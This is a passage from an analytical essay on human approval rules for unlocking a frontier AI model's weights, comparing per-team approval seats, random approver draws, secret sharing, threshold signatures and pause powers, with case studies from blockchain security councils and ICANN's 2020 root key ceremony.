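| Legal ⊗ Security | Two different people, one from each team |
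| Legal ⊙ Security | One from each team, or a single person who belongs to both |
| Legal⁺ | One or more people, all of them lawyers |

The rule of one seat per team is written Research ⊗ Security ⊗ Legal. If the rule used ⊙ instead, a security approver who also joined the research team could fill both seats, and the smallest group able to bypass the rule would shrink from three people to two. A reader of the English version could easily miss this weakness.

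A term does not allow extra participants. Research ⊗ Security ⊗ Legal accepts exactly three people, so a second lawyer's signature would make the group invalid. Adding "⊙ All⁺" to the end lets anyone else sign too. An approval rule should normally include this, because an extra approval does no harm and rejecting one would frustrate honest staff.

For a leader with loyal subordinates, the most useful feature of the algebra is that a named set can represent any attribute, including a reporting line. The company could write the rule as

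Research ⊗ Security ⊗ (Legal ⊓ ¬ReportsToChiefExecutive)

where the last set contains everyone below the chief executive on the organisation chart. If a reorganisation moved a lawyer into the chief executive's line, that lawyer would stop qualifying for the third seat at once, without anybody having to notice the problem. The protection depends on who maintains the set. If the personnel department answers to the chief executive, it could leave a subordinate off the list.

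Li and Wang deliberately limited the operators ¬ and ⁺ to conditions on a single person. The phrase "not both an accountant and a manager" is clear when it describes one person but unclear when it describes a group. Under the obvious definition, any three people would satisfy ¬(Accountant ⊙ Manager), even if all three were both accountants and managers, because no group of more than two people can satisfy the expression inside the brackets.

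A computer can also check a formal rule for mistakes before anyone relies on it. For example, no group can satisfy Legal ⊓ (Research ⊗ Security), although it looks reasonable, because the first part accepts only one person and the second requires two. An approval rule like this would lock the model permanently. Li and Wang prove that such errors can be found quickly when a rule contains no "not" and no lists of named individuals. In general, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. A frontier developer's rules would probably be short enough for this not to matter.

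### How blockchain councils guarantee an outsider

Arbitrum, Optimism and Celo are rollups, networks that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results to it. Software called a proof system checks the results. Because the software may have bugs, a security council can usually override it, but a dishonest council could use that power to steal users' money.

In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (2022), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed that these councils have at least eight members and require at least 75% of them to approve. He also proposed that the members from outside the organisation that runs the rollup be numerous enough to block approval.

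L2BEAT turned the proposal into a public rating, set out in *The Stages Framework*. The current text keeps the first two conditions but replaces the third with a requirement that members be sufficiently diverse. It counts all the keys held by one organisation as a single member, much as a designer merges approvers under common control. However, Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lists all three original conditions as requirements for the rating.

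The three conditions guarantee only that insiders need approval from at least one outsider. Suppose a council has n members, of whom m are insiders, and an action needs t approvals. A blocking group has n − t + 1 members, and the condition on outsiders requires at least that many outsiders, so n − m ≥ n − t + 1. This simplifies to m ≤ t − 1, so the number of outsiders the insiders need, t − m, is at least one. With a threshold of 6 of 8 and three outsiders, the operator has five votes and has to recruit just one person.

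The 75% threshold does not add to this guarantee, because the condition on outsiders would ensure one outsider at any threshold. A higher threshold also lets the operator hold more seats while still meeting that condition. The operator could hold four of eight seats if approval took five votes, and five seats if it took six.

In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) calculated how likely a council is to fail if each member has an independent 10% chance of doing the wrong thing. If approval takes six of eight members, the chance that at least six fail is 0.0023%. But if the five insiders all obey the operator, only one of the three outsiders has to fail, and the chance rises to 27%. Buterin acknowledges that members may collude or fall to the same coercion or attack, and says the outside blocking group is still a far from perfect remedy.

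A designer who wants the leader to need q outsiders has to limit the insiders to t − q. There are two ways to do this, with different side effects:

| Threshold | Insiders | Outsiders needed | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 of 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 of 12 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

Raising the threshold makes honest work easier to block. Replacing two insiders with outsiders adds more protection than that and leaves the size of a blocking group unchanged. On Buterin's 10% assumption, it reduces the operator's chance of getting enough approvals from 27% to 0.86%. It also gives outsiders more power to obstruct. L2BEAT's *Stages update* explains that L2BEAT later revised its rating partly because a bribed minority can do harm by refusing to act.

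The last row of the table describes Base. Coinbase holds one of the 12 seats, so it needs eight of the other 11 members. The published roster for February 2026 includes a former member of Coinbase's legal team and a former core contributor to Base. If both sided with Coinbase, it would need six others. Several more members run products built on Base, and one of the selection criteria is "strong alignment with Base's mission and values". These members do not work for Coinbase and would suffer if someone hijacked the network. But members who depend on Coinbase's goodwill are easier for it to recruit, so the need for eight votes offers less protection than it would if all 11 members were independent.

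How members get their seats seems to matter at least as much as the threshold. L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's operator cannot count on any member of the elected council to sign automatically, and that members often debate proposals at length. At Taiko, another rollup, the company's team chose all nine members, some of whom are its employees. Scroll had a 9 of 12 council of independent, technically skilled members who often found errors in the company's instructions. The Scroll team then removed the council on its own, without the token-holder vote that L2BEAT thinks it should have held. Even a well-chosen threshold gives little protection if the operator can abolish the council.

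Under the three conditions, the fictional developer would need 7 of 9 signatures, since 75% of nine is 6.75. The three lawyers could then block any approval together, so the chief executive would need at least one of them. Requiring one signer from each team achieves the same with three signatures instead of seven.

### Drawing approvers at random

Under the rule of one seat per team, the chief executive can still choose whom to ask. If one lawyer refuses, the executive can try the other two, and only one person in each team has to agree. This is why the chance of success in the earlier calculation was 11%, even though each lawyer had only a 5% chance of colluding.

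*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes a suggestion by David Clark and David Wilson, who proposed a security policy for businesses in 1987. The system selects the people for an operation at random, so conspirators can work together safely only if they happen to be chosen together.

Suppose the fictional developer's software picks one approver from each team at random and accepts no substitutes. The chance that the chosen researcher, security approver and lawyer all collude is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.25%, about a ninth of the earlier figure. If the six subordinates either all comply or all refuse, the chance is 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%, compared with 7.1% without random selection.

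A random draw makes recruiting approvers in advance less likely to work. A chief executive who has won over one of the three lawyers has only a one in three chance that the software picks that lawyer, and would have to win over all three to be sure. The draw does not change the list of bypass coalitions, because any of the 27 trios could still be drawn.

The draw should supplement the seats for each team, not replace them. If the software drew any three of the nine approvers, almost a quarter of requests would go to a panel made up entirely of the chief executive's subordinates.

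Most of the benefit disappears if an executive can withdraw a refused request and file it again. Repeated draws would eventually select the most compliant member of each team, and the chance of success would climb back towards 11%. The software should therefore lock the text of a request before the draw and send any repeat of it to the same panel. Each refusal should also go on a record that someone outside the executive's reporting line reads.

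Absent approvers are harder to deal with. If the software replaces anyone who is unavailable, an executive can get a reluctant security approver replaced by sending them on a business trip. But legitimate requests have to wait for people to return from holiday if the software never replaces anyone. A reasonable compromise is to draw a substitute only after someone outside the leader's reporting line has confirmed the absence.

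Approvers should be drawn at random rather than assigned by a rota. Simon and Zurko describe a commercial security device whose users divided their authorising officers into two groups. Each day, a manager chose one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed one officer from each group. This ensured that the approvers came from different groups, but it still let the manager choose them, which a random draw should prevent. Even a random daily rota would let a leader wait for a favourable day, so the draw should come after the request. The source of the random numbers also has to be outside the leader's control, since anyone who can predict or repeat a draw can choose the panel.

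### Making the missing approval mathematically necessary

Most companies would enforce these rules with a workflow system, software that moves a task through fixed steps and checks who performs each one. Li and Wang give the example of a company that shares classified documents with business partners. Its security officer decides that two managers must take part. The system's designer then adds two approval steps, which different managers must complete before an administrator retrieves the document from the archive.

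A workflow system can enforce elaborate rules, including random draws, on everyone who uses it, but it doesn't protect against the people who run it. In this one, the administrator has access to the archive and could probably send a document without starting the workflow, and whoever maintains the software could delete the approval steps.

Cryptography can remove some of this trust. The company encrypts the model weights and divides the decryption key among the approvers. Even a person with full control of the storage system cannot read the weights without enough pieces of the key.

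Shamir introduced the problem with a puzzle about physical locks. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. By the same reasoning, the fictional developer's 3 of 9 rule would take 36 locks, one for each pair of approvers, because no two may open the door on their own. Each approver would carry 28 keys.

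His solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Take a key that any two of three people should be able to recover, and let the key be the number 7. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2 and −4 becomes 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The three people receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

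- The first share is 7 + 3 = 10.
- The second share is 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- The third share is 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

The second and third people can combine their shares to find the key. The line rises by 5 − 2 = 3 at each step, so going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which becomes 7. The other two pairs get the same key.

One person alone learns nothing about the key. The first person knows that the key plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, but each of the 11 possible keys fits that fact with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. More computing power would not help, because the information is missing. A real key has dozens of digits, so guessing it is hopeless.

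For a threshold of k, Shamir replaces the line with a curve that k points determine, such as a parabola when k is three. Each share is no larger than the key. He also showed how to issue new shares without changing the key, so that stolen old shares can't be combined with new ones to recover it.

In cryptography, as elsewhere, a leader can meet a plain threshold with the help of loyal subordinates. Shamir notes that under a threshold of three, a dishonest executive would need at least two accomplices. A chief executive could find both among the subordinates who hold shares of the key.

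### Dividing a key by team

*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes compartmented schemes, which solve this problem. In its example, an action under a treaty requires approval from two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team, and extra Russian approvals cannot replace a missing American one.

Benaloh and Leichter found a simple way to build such schemes. If the rule requires several parts together, the company splits the key into random numbers that add up to it. If any one of several parts is enough, it gives each the same number. For a threshold, it uses Shamir's method. The company repeats these steps from the outermost part of the rule inward, which turns any combination of AND, OR and thresholds into shares.

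The rule of one seat per team is especially easy. If the key is 7 and the company uses remainders after division by 11, it could randomly choose 4 for research and 9 for security. The legal team's number must then be 5, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7. All three researchers receive 4, all three security approvers receive 9, and all three lawyers receive 5. The physical equivalent is a door with three locks and one key per person, which is far simpler than the 36 locks needed to let any three of the nine people open it.

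If the chief executive's six subordinates pool everything they have, they still know only the numbers 4 and 9. The lawyers' number could be anything from 0 to 10, so the key could be too. Making all six comply, or replacing them with more obedient people, does not help, because the chief executive would still need the lawyers' number.

The company could require approval from two lawyers by using Shamir's method to divide the number 5 among several lawyers, so that any two can recover it. It could also give an outside body a mandatory share. Simmons describes a related design in which the shares are useless, even if all their holders collude, until someone supplies another piece of information. The company's board committee could hold that piece and keep the model locked except during approved testing periods.

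Shares cannot enforce a random draw. Once all nine approvers hold their shares, any one researcher, one security approver and one lawyer among them can combine theirs, even if the software did not draw those three. A company that wants both protections could store the shares on devices that respond only after checking the result of the draw, but the approvers would then depend on whoever controls the devices.

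### After someone has reassembled the key

Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. In Shamir's cheque-signing company, executives insert their cards into a machine, which assembles a temporary copy of the signing key, uses it and destroys it. If someone has altered the machine to save the copy, whoever has that copy can sign cheques without the executives. For the fictional developer, one legitimate request could give the machine's operator permanent access to the weights. Issuing new shares would not help, because the operator would already have the key.

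The same danger exists at the start. Whoever creates the key and divides it knows the whole key, and could keep it.

Threshold signing avoids both problems for approvals. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. In threshold signing, each approver's device uses its share of the secret key to compute part of a signature on one request. Combining enough parts produces a complete signature, and no machine ever holds the complete key. The devices can also create their shares jointly, so that nobody knows the key even at the start.

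To see how this is possible using the numbers from the previous example, suppose a computer turns the request into the number 3, and signing means multiplying this number by the key. The researcher's device computes 4 × 3 = 12, which becomes 1. The security approver's device gets 27, which becomes 5, and the lawyer's gets 15, which becomes 4. These three results add up to 10. Multiplying 3 by the full key gives 21, which also becomes 10, so the parts have produced the right signature without anyone assembling the key.

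This toy version would be useless in practice because anyone could divide 10 by 3 to recover the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse, and whose results still combine correctly.

A stolen signature is less useful to a thief than a stolen key. If the request names a person, a purpose and an expiry time, the signature permits only that session. The finished signature may not reveal which approvers contributed to it, so the company should keep a separate record of them.

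Most rollup councils use a simpler arrangement, in which each member has their own ordinary key and a program on the blockchain counts the valid signatures. There is no shared key to steal, and anyone can see who signed. This works well on a blockchain because many independent computers run the program and check one another. An AI developer would run the equivalent program on its own servers, where an administrator could change it.

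Threshold signing has the same limit. A signature proves that the right people agreed, but it only protects the system if the gate refuses requests without one. If two platform engineers can remove that check, or if all the approvers' devices run under one cloud account as Multichain's did, the leader can proceed without the lawyers' agreement.

Encrypting the weights makes the gate harder to bypass, and devices can jointly decrypt a file much as they jointly sign a request. But a computer has to hold the weights in readable form to run the model, and anyone who can copy that computer's memory can take them. The company would therefore need to run the unrestricted model on hardware that checks the signature itself and prevents its own administrators from reading the memory. Any change to the software on that hardware would have to meet the same approval rule, or the engineers who maintain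 it could again work together to bypass the gate.

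## Separating the power to permit from the power to stop

The rules so far make a sensitive action harder to start. A company also has to decide who can stop one that is already under way. The power to stop is the right to pause, delay or revoke an action. Giving the same people both this power and the power to permit, under the same rule, leaves a gap in the controls.

Suppose the fictional developer requires one approver from each team both to open a session with the unrestricted model and to close it early. The six researchers and security approvers are all the chief executive's subordinates, so the chief executive has to win over only one lawyer to open a session for an improper purpose. If that lawyer later has second thoughts, closing the session also takes a researcher and a security approver. If the three researchers refuse, the session stays open even if every lawyer wants it closed.

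Plain thresholds have the same problem. The fewest people who can force an action and the fewest who can block it always add up to one more than the size of the group, so each extra signature required means that forcing an action takes one more person and blocking it takes one fewer. This helps when the danger is the group's own action, but it hurts when the group has to act to undo harm that someone else has started.

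### Paying people to do nothing

L2BEAT found this gap at OP Mainnet, Optimism's main network. Before paying out withdrawals, software on Ethereum checks them against short summaries of the network's accounts. Normally, anyone can propose a summary or challenge a false one. But in case the proof system had bugs, the Optimism Foundation could switch to a mode in which only it could do either. L2BEAT had accepted this as safe because the security council could overturn a false summary during the seven days before it took effect.

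Overturning a summary took 10 of the council's 13 members. In January 2025, L2BEAT described how the foundation could exploit this. It could switch to the restricted mode, bribe four members to do nothing, propose a false summary, wait seven days and take all the money. The other nine members could object as much as they liked, but they would be one signature short. Raising the threshold makes the attack easier:

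| Threshold | Members needed to force a change | Members needed to protect a false summary |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 of 13 | 10 | 4 |
| 13 of 13 | 13 | 1 |

Bribing a member to withhold a signature is probably also cheaper than bribing one to sign, because a member who signs to authorize a theft leaves evidence, while one who fails to sign its reversal can claim to have been asleep or unconvinced.

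Since 31 July 2025, L2BEAT has required that, bugs aside, nobody can push through an invalid withdrawal or block a valid one indefinitely without compromising at least 75% of the council. A council can still have a high threshold for changing the software, but the network has to stay safe even if so many members fail to act that the council can't reach that threshold.

### The odds of capture and paralysis

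Buterin's model, with its independent 10% failure rate, also covers councils that fail to act. A "broken" member both signs what they should refuse and fails to sign what they should approve. The first two rows below use the councils in the model, and the third applies the same assumption to a unanimous one:

| Council | Broken members can force a wrong decision | Broken members can prevent a right one |
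|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.0023% | 3.8% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.000001% | 57% |

The 6 of 8 council is over 100 times less likely than the 4 of 7 council to force a wrong decision, but 14 times more likely to be unable to make a right one. Buterin accepts this because the 6 of 8 council is mainly a backup, so a deadlock does harm only if the proof system also fails. If that failure has probability p, the total risk with the 6 of 8 council is about 3.8% × p + 0.0023%. The 4 of 7 council can overrule the proof system at any time, so its risk is 0.27% regardless of p. The 6 of 8 council is therefore safer whenever p is below about 7%. If p were below about one in 41,000, the network would be safer still if the council could not intervene at all.

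A loyal bloc affects the two columns very differently. A company with five loyal insiders on the 6 of 8 council still needs one outsider to force a decision. But it can block one alone, because that takes only three votes, so the chance of paralysis rises from 3.8% to 100%.

Buterin suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two, which would give the others time to sign. With five loyal insiders, a needed delay would be missed only if all three outsiders failed to act. If each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of that is 0.1%. But a delay only helps when members are slow or hard to reach. If the company controls a blocking group, withdrawals resume when the delay ends, so what happens when nobody acts matters as much as who can start a delay.

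### The walkaway test

Some networks met the new requirement by letting a small minority of the council step in. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes how three of the 12 council members at Starknet, another rollup, could take over if its operator went offline or censored users, so the safeguard would fail only if ten refused. At Kinto, a smaller rollup, a false summary could go through only if all eight members declined to dispute it.

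L2BEAT doubted that Starknet's safeguard would work in practice. To take over, the council would have to run demanding computing equipment, and it was unclear whether it could do so in time. Nobody had specified how a censored user would contact the council, either. L2BEAT therefore proposed a walkaway test, under which the network must remain safe even if its council is "permanently inactive". The council could still change the software and handle emergencies caused by bugs, but routine safety could not depend on it.

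*Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a reply also posted on Starknet's forum, objects that the test belongs at a later stage of L2BEAT's rating. It argues that the test would require complete self-sufficiency instead of recovery with an honest council's help. It also argues that the test would leave almost no difference between the second and third ratings, which L2BEAT acknowledges. For now, it adds, users should worry more about who decides which transactions go through than about a council falling silent. As of April 2026, L2BEAT's published rules did not include the test.

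These objections mostly concern when a network should have to pass the test. The counterproposal itself calls for protection against an inactive council at the next stage. An AI developer has no ratings to preserve and can pass more easily than a rollup can. A rollup that locks itself leaves people without their money, whereas keeping an unrestricted model locked for a long time delays research. If every approver at the fictional developer disappeared, open sessions should close and no new ones should start.

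However, the logs and monitoring should keep running. Pausing them removes a safeguard, even though the button is labeled "stop". The company should treat switching off a safeguard as a sensitive action that needs full approval.

### Approvals that expire and actions that wait

Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 because old approvals still worked and nothing delayed their use. Any two of the five members of its security council could authorise administrative changes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), North Korean agents posing as a trading firm spent months befriending Drift's staff. They then got two council members to sign transactions without realising that these would hand over control of the exchange. Transactions on the blockchain Drift used normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that kept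 them valid indefinitely.

TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) reports that Drift had moved to a setup with no waiting period on 27 March, five days before the theft. The withdrawals took about 12 minutes. With a delay, the three council members who had signed nothing would have had a chance to notice. Crowell & Moring recommend 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution for major actions. A change that shortens a waiting period should take effect only after the old period has passed, because otherwise a leader could remove the delay and act the same day.

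A waiting period works best when somebody can stop the action during it. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) sets out a standard for updating the trusted keys that internet software uses to check domain names. The software waits at least 30 days before trusting a new key signed with an existing one, but a revocation is permanent and takes effect as soon as the software sees it.

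Suppose a site has two keys, A and B, and a thief steals B and uses it to introduce a third, C. The owner has 30 days to revoke B. If C depended on B alone, the software then drops C. The thief cannot revoke A, because revoking a key requires a signature from that key. An AI company could similarly impose a waiting period on new approvers and replacement keys, while letting any approver cancel their own key immediately.

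### Rules for the fictional developer

Small groups can usually stop things faster than large ones. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. Fixed groups of key holders, sometimes a single person, typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes. Designated committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes took days or weeks. Committees had a higher success rate than key holders (54% compared with 38%), but there were only nine committee cases, and the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack.

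High-threshold bodies do sometimes intervene. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), Arbitrum's 9-of-12 council recovered about $71 million from a thief's account on 21 April 2026, three days after the theft. One member described "countless hours of debates". The money was still in the account, but someone who had copied an AI model's weights could have moved them anywhere by then.

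The fictional developer could therefore use the following rules, with time limits chosen for illustration:

| Action | Who can take it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open a session | One approver from each team | The session closes after 8 hours |
| Revoke a session | Any one approver | Immediate, and a new session needs new approvals |
| Pause all access | Any one approver | The pause lapses after 24 hours |
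| Renew a pause | The board committee | Up to 7 days at a time |
| Copy the weights, appoint an approver or change these rules | One approver from each team | Takes effect after 7 days unless any approver objects |

An objection in the last row would send the request to the board committee, and the request would lapse unless the committee confirmed it. Paying committee members to do nothing would therefore not get the request approved. The committee also decides whether to renew a pause, because if renewal required the agreement of the chief executive's subordinates, they could end any pause by staying silent.

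The clock on each session should keep running during a pause. Since a session lasts eight hours and a pause lasts 24, every session that was open when the pause began will have closed before the pause lapses, and the chief executive would have to ask for approval again.

The earlier scenario, in which each subordinate goes along with the chief executive with probability 50% and each lawyer with probability 5%, gives a rough idea of how much the stopping rule matters. The table shows the chance that an improper session continues because too few people are willing to stop it:

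| Rule for stopping | All nine decide separately | The six subordinates act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Any 7 of 9 | 69% | 50% |
| One from each team | 23% | 50% |
| Any 3 of 9 | 0.29% | 7.1% |
| Any 1 of 9 | 0.0002% | 0.006% |

The last row is surely too optimistic. It assumes that all nine people know about the session, so the gate should notify them automatically through a system that the chief executive does not control. Cutting off a session that the boss is using may also take more courage than declining to approve it. But the gap between the rows is so large that the ranking would hold under much worse assumptions.

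Revoking a session also has to end whatever the session started. After a theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours. Elem and Talmon report that the thief still got away with 78.5% of the funds by using signed permissions to move them through an address that Sonic had not frozen. At an AI company, a revoked session could leave behind access keys or running jobs, and the gate should cancel both.

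The Balancer theft is also a reason not to let the power to pause expire, even if each pause does. Balancer's pools of funds had a pause function that stopped working after a fixed period, so that nobody could interfere with them forever. During the attack, the team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones, whose period had run out. Elem and Talmon recommend ending such a power only after specific security milestones, and requiring the bodies that hold it to seek periodic reauthorisation. At the fictional developer, the board committee should decide on reauthorisation, because a chief executive could remove the safeguard by failing to renew it.

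### When someone abuses the power to stop

A person who can stop anything can use that power as leverage. Security approvers might revoke every session for a research project until its managers agreed to an unrelated demand. The chief executive could abuse the power too, for example by telling a subordinate to pause safety tests that threatened a product launch.

A body with the power to stop a system can do less damage if its pauses are short. L2BEAT allows bodies outside a security council to pause a network only if the pause expires and a cooling-off period follows. Without an expiry, such a body could pause the network and bribe a few council members not to lift the pause.

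Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* gives an optional deputy the power to pause withdrawals but not to resume them. The council can dismiss the deputy at any time. A pause lapses after three months, and nobody can repeat it until the council resets the mechanism. However, someone could extend a pause to six months by pausing a single network and then, just before that pause lapsed, pausing all the networks that share the mechanism. An AI company that allowed separate pauses for one project and for the whole company would have to close the same loophole.

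Weekly limits on cooling-off periods should apply to each reporting line. At the fictional developer, the chief executive's six subordinates would share one 24-hour pause a week, and the lawyers would have their own. If each approver could call one pause a week instead, the six subordinates could take turns and keep the model locked six days a week. A single limit for everyone would be worse, because the chief executive could have a subordinate use up the week's only pause on Monday and then begin the abuse on Tuesday, when nobody else could call one. Revoking an individual session should have no weekly limit.

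ZKsync, another rollup, requires more approvals for longer stops. Under its *Schedule 3*, three of the eight council members can freeze the network for 12 hours, and six can freeze it for seven days. After both freezes, another requires an emergency change approved by six council members, five of eight "guardians" and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation. These rising thresholds guard against repeated renewal, a familiar problem with government emergency powers. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948.

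A proposal on the governance site Goverland cut ZKsync's council from 12 members to eight. It reduced most thresholds in proportion but kept three signatures for the short freeze, to guarantee a minimum number of participants. Six members can now prevent a short freeze by not signing, whereas before it took ten. Three signatures would be too many for the fictional developer, because only three of its approvers are outside the chief executive's reporting line. Winning over one lawyer would be enough to prevent a pause.

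Requiring reasons also discourages obstruction. ZKsync's *Schedule 4* lets five of the eight guardians veto a proposal, but they must publish a justification within 48 hours. At an AI company, an approver who stops something should explain why to the board committee. Having to explain it to the chief executive instead would deter approvers from stopping something the chief executive wants. The committee would soon notice if one team's objections always coincided with its budget disputes.

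If a team refuses every request, legitimate work needs another way to get approved. ZKsync's guardians can approve an ordinary software change when the council is unwilling or unable to, but the change then takes effect only 30 days after the review period began. The fictional developer could let the board committee fill an obstructive team's seat after a week. This would add to the list of coalitions that could bypass the controls, but the chief executive would still need at least one outsider, as long as the committee stayed independent.

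The guardians can also veto proposals to remove guardians, which makes five of them very hard to remove. The board committee should therefore be able to remove an approver who abuses the power to stop, and neither the approver nor the chief executive should be able to veto that decision.

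## Calculating the cost in speed and availability

An approval rule that can stop a chief executive can also delay a researcher who needs the model the same day. Before adopting the rule, a company can estimate how often such delays will happen, using the same kind of arithmetic as for collusion.

### The chance of approval within an hour

Suppose that each approver at the fictional developer has a 70% chance of answering a request within an hour, independently of the others. Under the 3 of 9 rule, an honest request then has a 99.6% chance of getting its approvals in time. Under the rule of one seat per team, the chance that a given team has someone available is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance that all three teams do is 92%. If the software picks one approver per team at random and accepts no substitutes, all three have to be available, and the chance falls to 0.7³, or 34%.

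The table sets these figures beside the chance that the chief executive gets an improper request approved, if each of the six subordinates complies with probability 50% and each lawyer with probability 5%:

| Rule | Honest request approved within an hour | Improper request approved, subordinates decide separately | Improper request approved, subordinates act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 99.6% | 69% | 50% |
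| Any 6 of 9 | 73% | 3.1% | 50% |
| One from each team | 92% | 11% | 7.1% |
| One randomly named approver per team | 34% | 1.25% | 2.5% |

A council that needs 6 of 8 approvals, as some rollups have, would approve 55% of honest requests in time.

Random naming greatly reduces the chance of quick approval here, but the effect shrinks if the requester can wait longer. If each named approver who hasn't yet answered has a 70% chance of answering in each further hour, all three will have answered within two hours 75% of the time, and within three hours 92% of the time. Random naming therefore takes three hours to reach the availability that the same rule reaches in one hour without it. The extra two hours hardly matter for a session that a researcher planned the day before.

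All these figures assume that absences are independent, which is as doubtful as assuming that dishonesty is. People in the same office go home at about the same time. An average of 70% could mean that every approver is available with probability 90% for 18 hours of the day and 10% for the other six. If those six hours are the same for everyone, the results change a good deal:

| Rule | Independent absences | Everyone away in the same six hours |
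|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 99.6% | 76% |
| One from each team | 92% | 75% |
| Any 6 of 9 | 73% | 74% |
| Any 6 of 8 | 55% | 72% |
| One randomly named approver per team | 34% | 55% |

The 3 of 9 rule loses most of its advantage because its spare approvers are asleep when they are needed. The most demanding rules do better than before because approvers tend to be away at the same times, which makes it more likely that they are all available at once.

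The company could put the three members of each team in different time zones, so that no two members' six bad hours overlap. That would raise the chance under the rule of one seat per team from 75% to 98%. But the same policy would lower the 6 of 8 council's chance from 72% to 60% if it spread the members' bad hours evenly around the clock, because two of the eight would always be in their bad hours.

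### Planning for the worst absences

A good average doesn't help on a day when all three lawyers are at the same conference. In *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009) proposed a way to state a guarantee for such days, an idea they first developed after Hurricane Katrina. A resiliency policy names the permissions a task needs and sets three numbers: s, d and t. An organisation complies if, whichever s people are absent, the rest can still form d separate teams of at most t members, with each team holding all the permissions.

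In one example, a finance office has five staff, and releasing money requires a team whose members together have permission to endorse the request, issue the cheque and log the transaction. Three of the five can endorse. The office can still form two separate teams after losing any one person, and one team after losing any two. It may not be able to form two teams after losing two people, because both could be endorsers, leaving only one.

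Checking a resiliency policy is NP-hard in general. But if the company needs only one team and does not limit its size, it only has to check that at least s + 1 people hold each permission, which is quick. Li, Tripunitara and Wang (2006) gave this test in an earlier version of the paper. Under the rule of one seat per team, three people can supply each team's approval, so the fictional developer can lose any two approvers. Under the 3 of 9 rule, it can lose any six.

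Resiliency and separation of duty can conflict. A company could satisfy any resiliency policy by giving everyone every permission, but it could satisfy any separation-of-duty policy by giving nobody any. Li and colleagues prove that the number of absences and the number of teams never make the two kinds of policy incompatible, because the company can always add people with the same permissions as existing staff. The conflict comes from the limit on team size. If a task must take at least three people but an emergency team may have only two, no assignment of permissions can satisfy both policies.

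The fictional developer's original emergency access, for example, let a single on-call engineer open the model at night. No company can keep that arrangement and also guarantee that reaching the model takes three people.

Even when the policies are compatible, meeting both takes more staff. Suppose a task needs n permissions, at least k people must be involved, and the company wants to tolerate s absences. Each permission needs s + 1 holders, which makes (s + 1) × n assignments. Nobody can hold more than n − k + 1 permissions, because someone with more could complete the task with one holder of each remaining permission, and the group would have fewer than k people. The company therefore needs at least (s + 1) × n ÷ (n − k + 1) people, and never fewer than k + s.

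With three permissions and two tolerated absences, five people are enough if the smallest coalition may have two members. If it must have three, the company needs nine people. Nine approvers are therefore the minimum for the fictional developer's rule, and tolerating a third absence would require 12 approvers.

Those three extra approvers would also make collusion easier. With four people in each team, the chance of approval within an hour rises from 92% to 98%, but the chance that the chief executive succeeds rises from 11% to 16%. A bypass still takes a coalition of at least three, but the executive has more people to ask.

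Each new approver also adds an account that somebody could steal. If each approver's key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets one from each team rises from 0.02% to 0.05%. The company can limit the damage by issuing approval keys that let someone else open a session but give their holders no access to the model or its weights.

### The root key ceremony of 2020

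The operators of the internet's root key normally hold a signing ceremony every three months, and three of the outside representatives assigned to the site have to attend. In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic made many participants unavailable at once. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* acknowledges that spreading the roles around the world reduces risk in normal times but made this ceremony very hard to hold. Without new signatures, software that checked the root key would have started rejecting domain names in July.

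ICANN's board approved a plan on 16 April. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) lists four options, from best to worst:

| Option | Who attends | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | The usual people, in Virginia | Depends on international travel |
| B | Only people based in the United States | All three US-based representatives must come |
| C | Only people based in Los Angeles | Not enough outside representatives in the room |
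| D | Nobody, and signing stops | High risk of widespread outages |

The ceremony took place a week later under option C, with seven people in a secure facility near Los Angeles. Four outside representatives had sent their credentials to four surrogates, according to Davies (2020), in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*. The surrogates were ICANN staff. The representatives took part by video link, and ICANN streamed the event live and published the recordings.

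Myasoedov (2020) objected on an operators' mailing list that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Kim Davies, who ran the organisation that manages the key, replied that confidence should not depend on the representatives alone. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Davies (2020) pointed to yearly outside audits and to published footage, software and logs that anyone can inspect.

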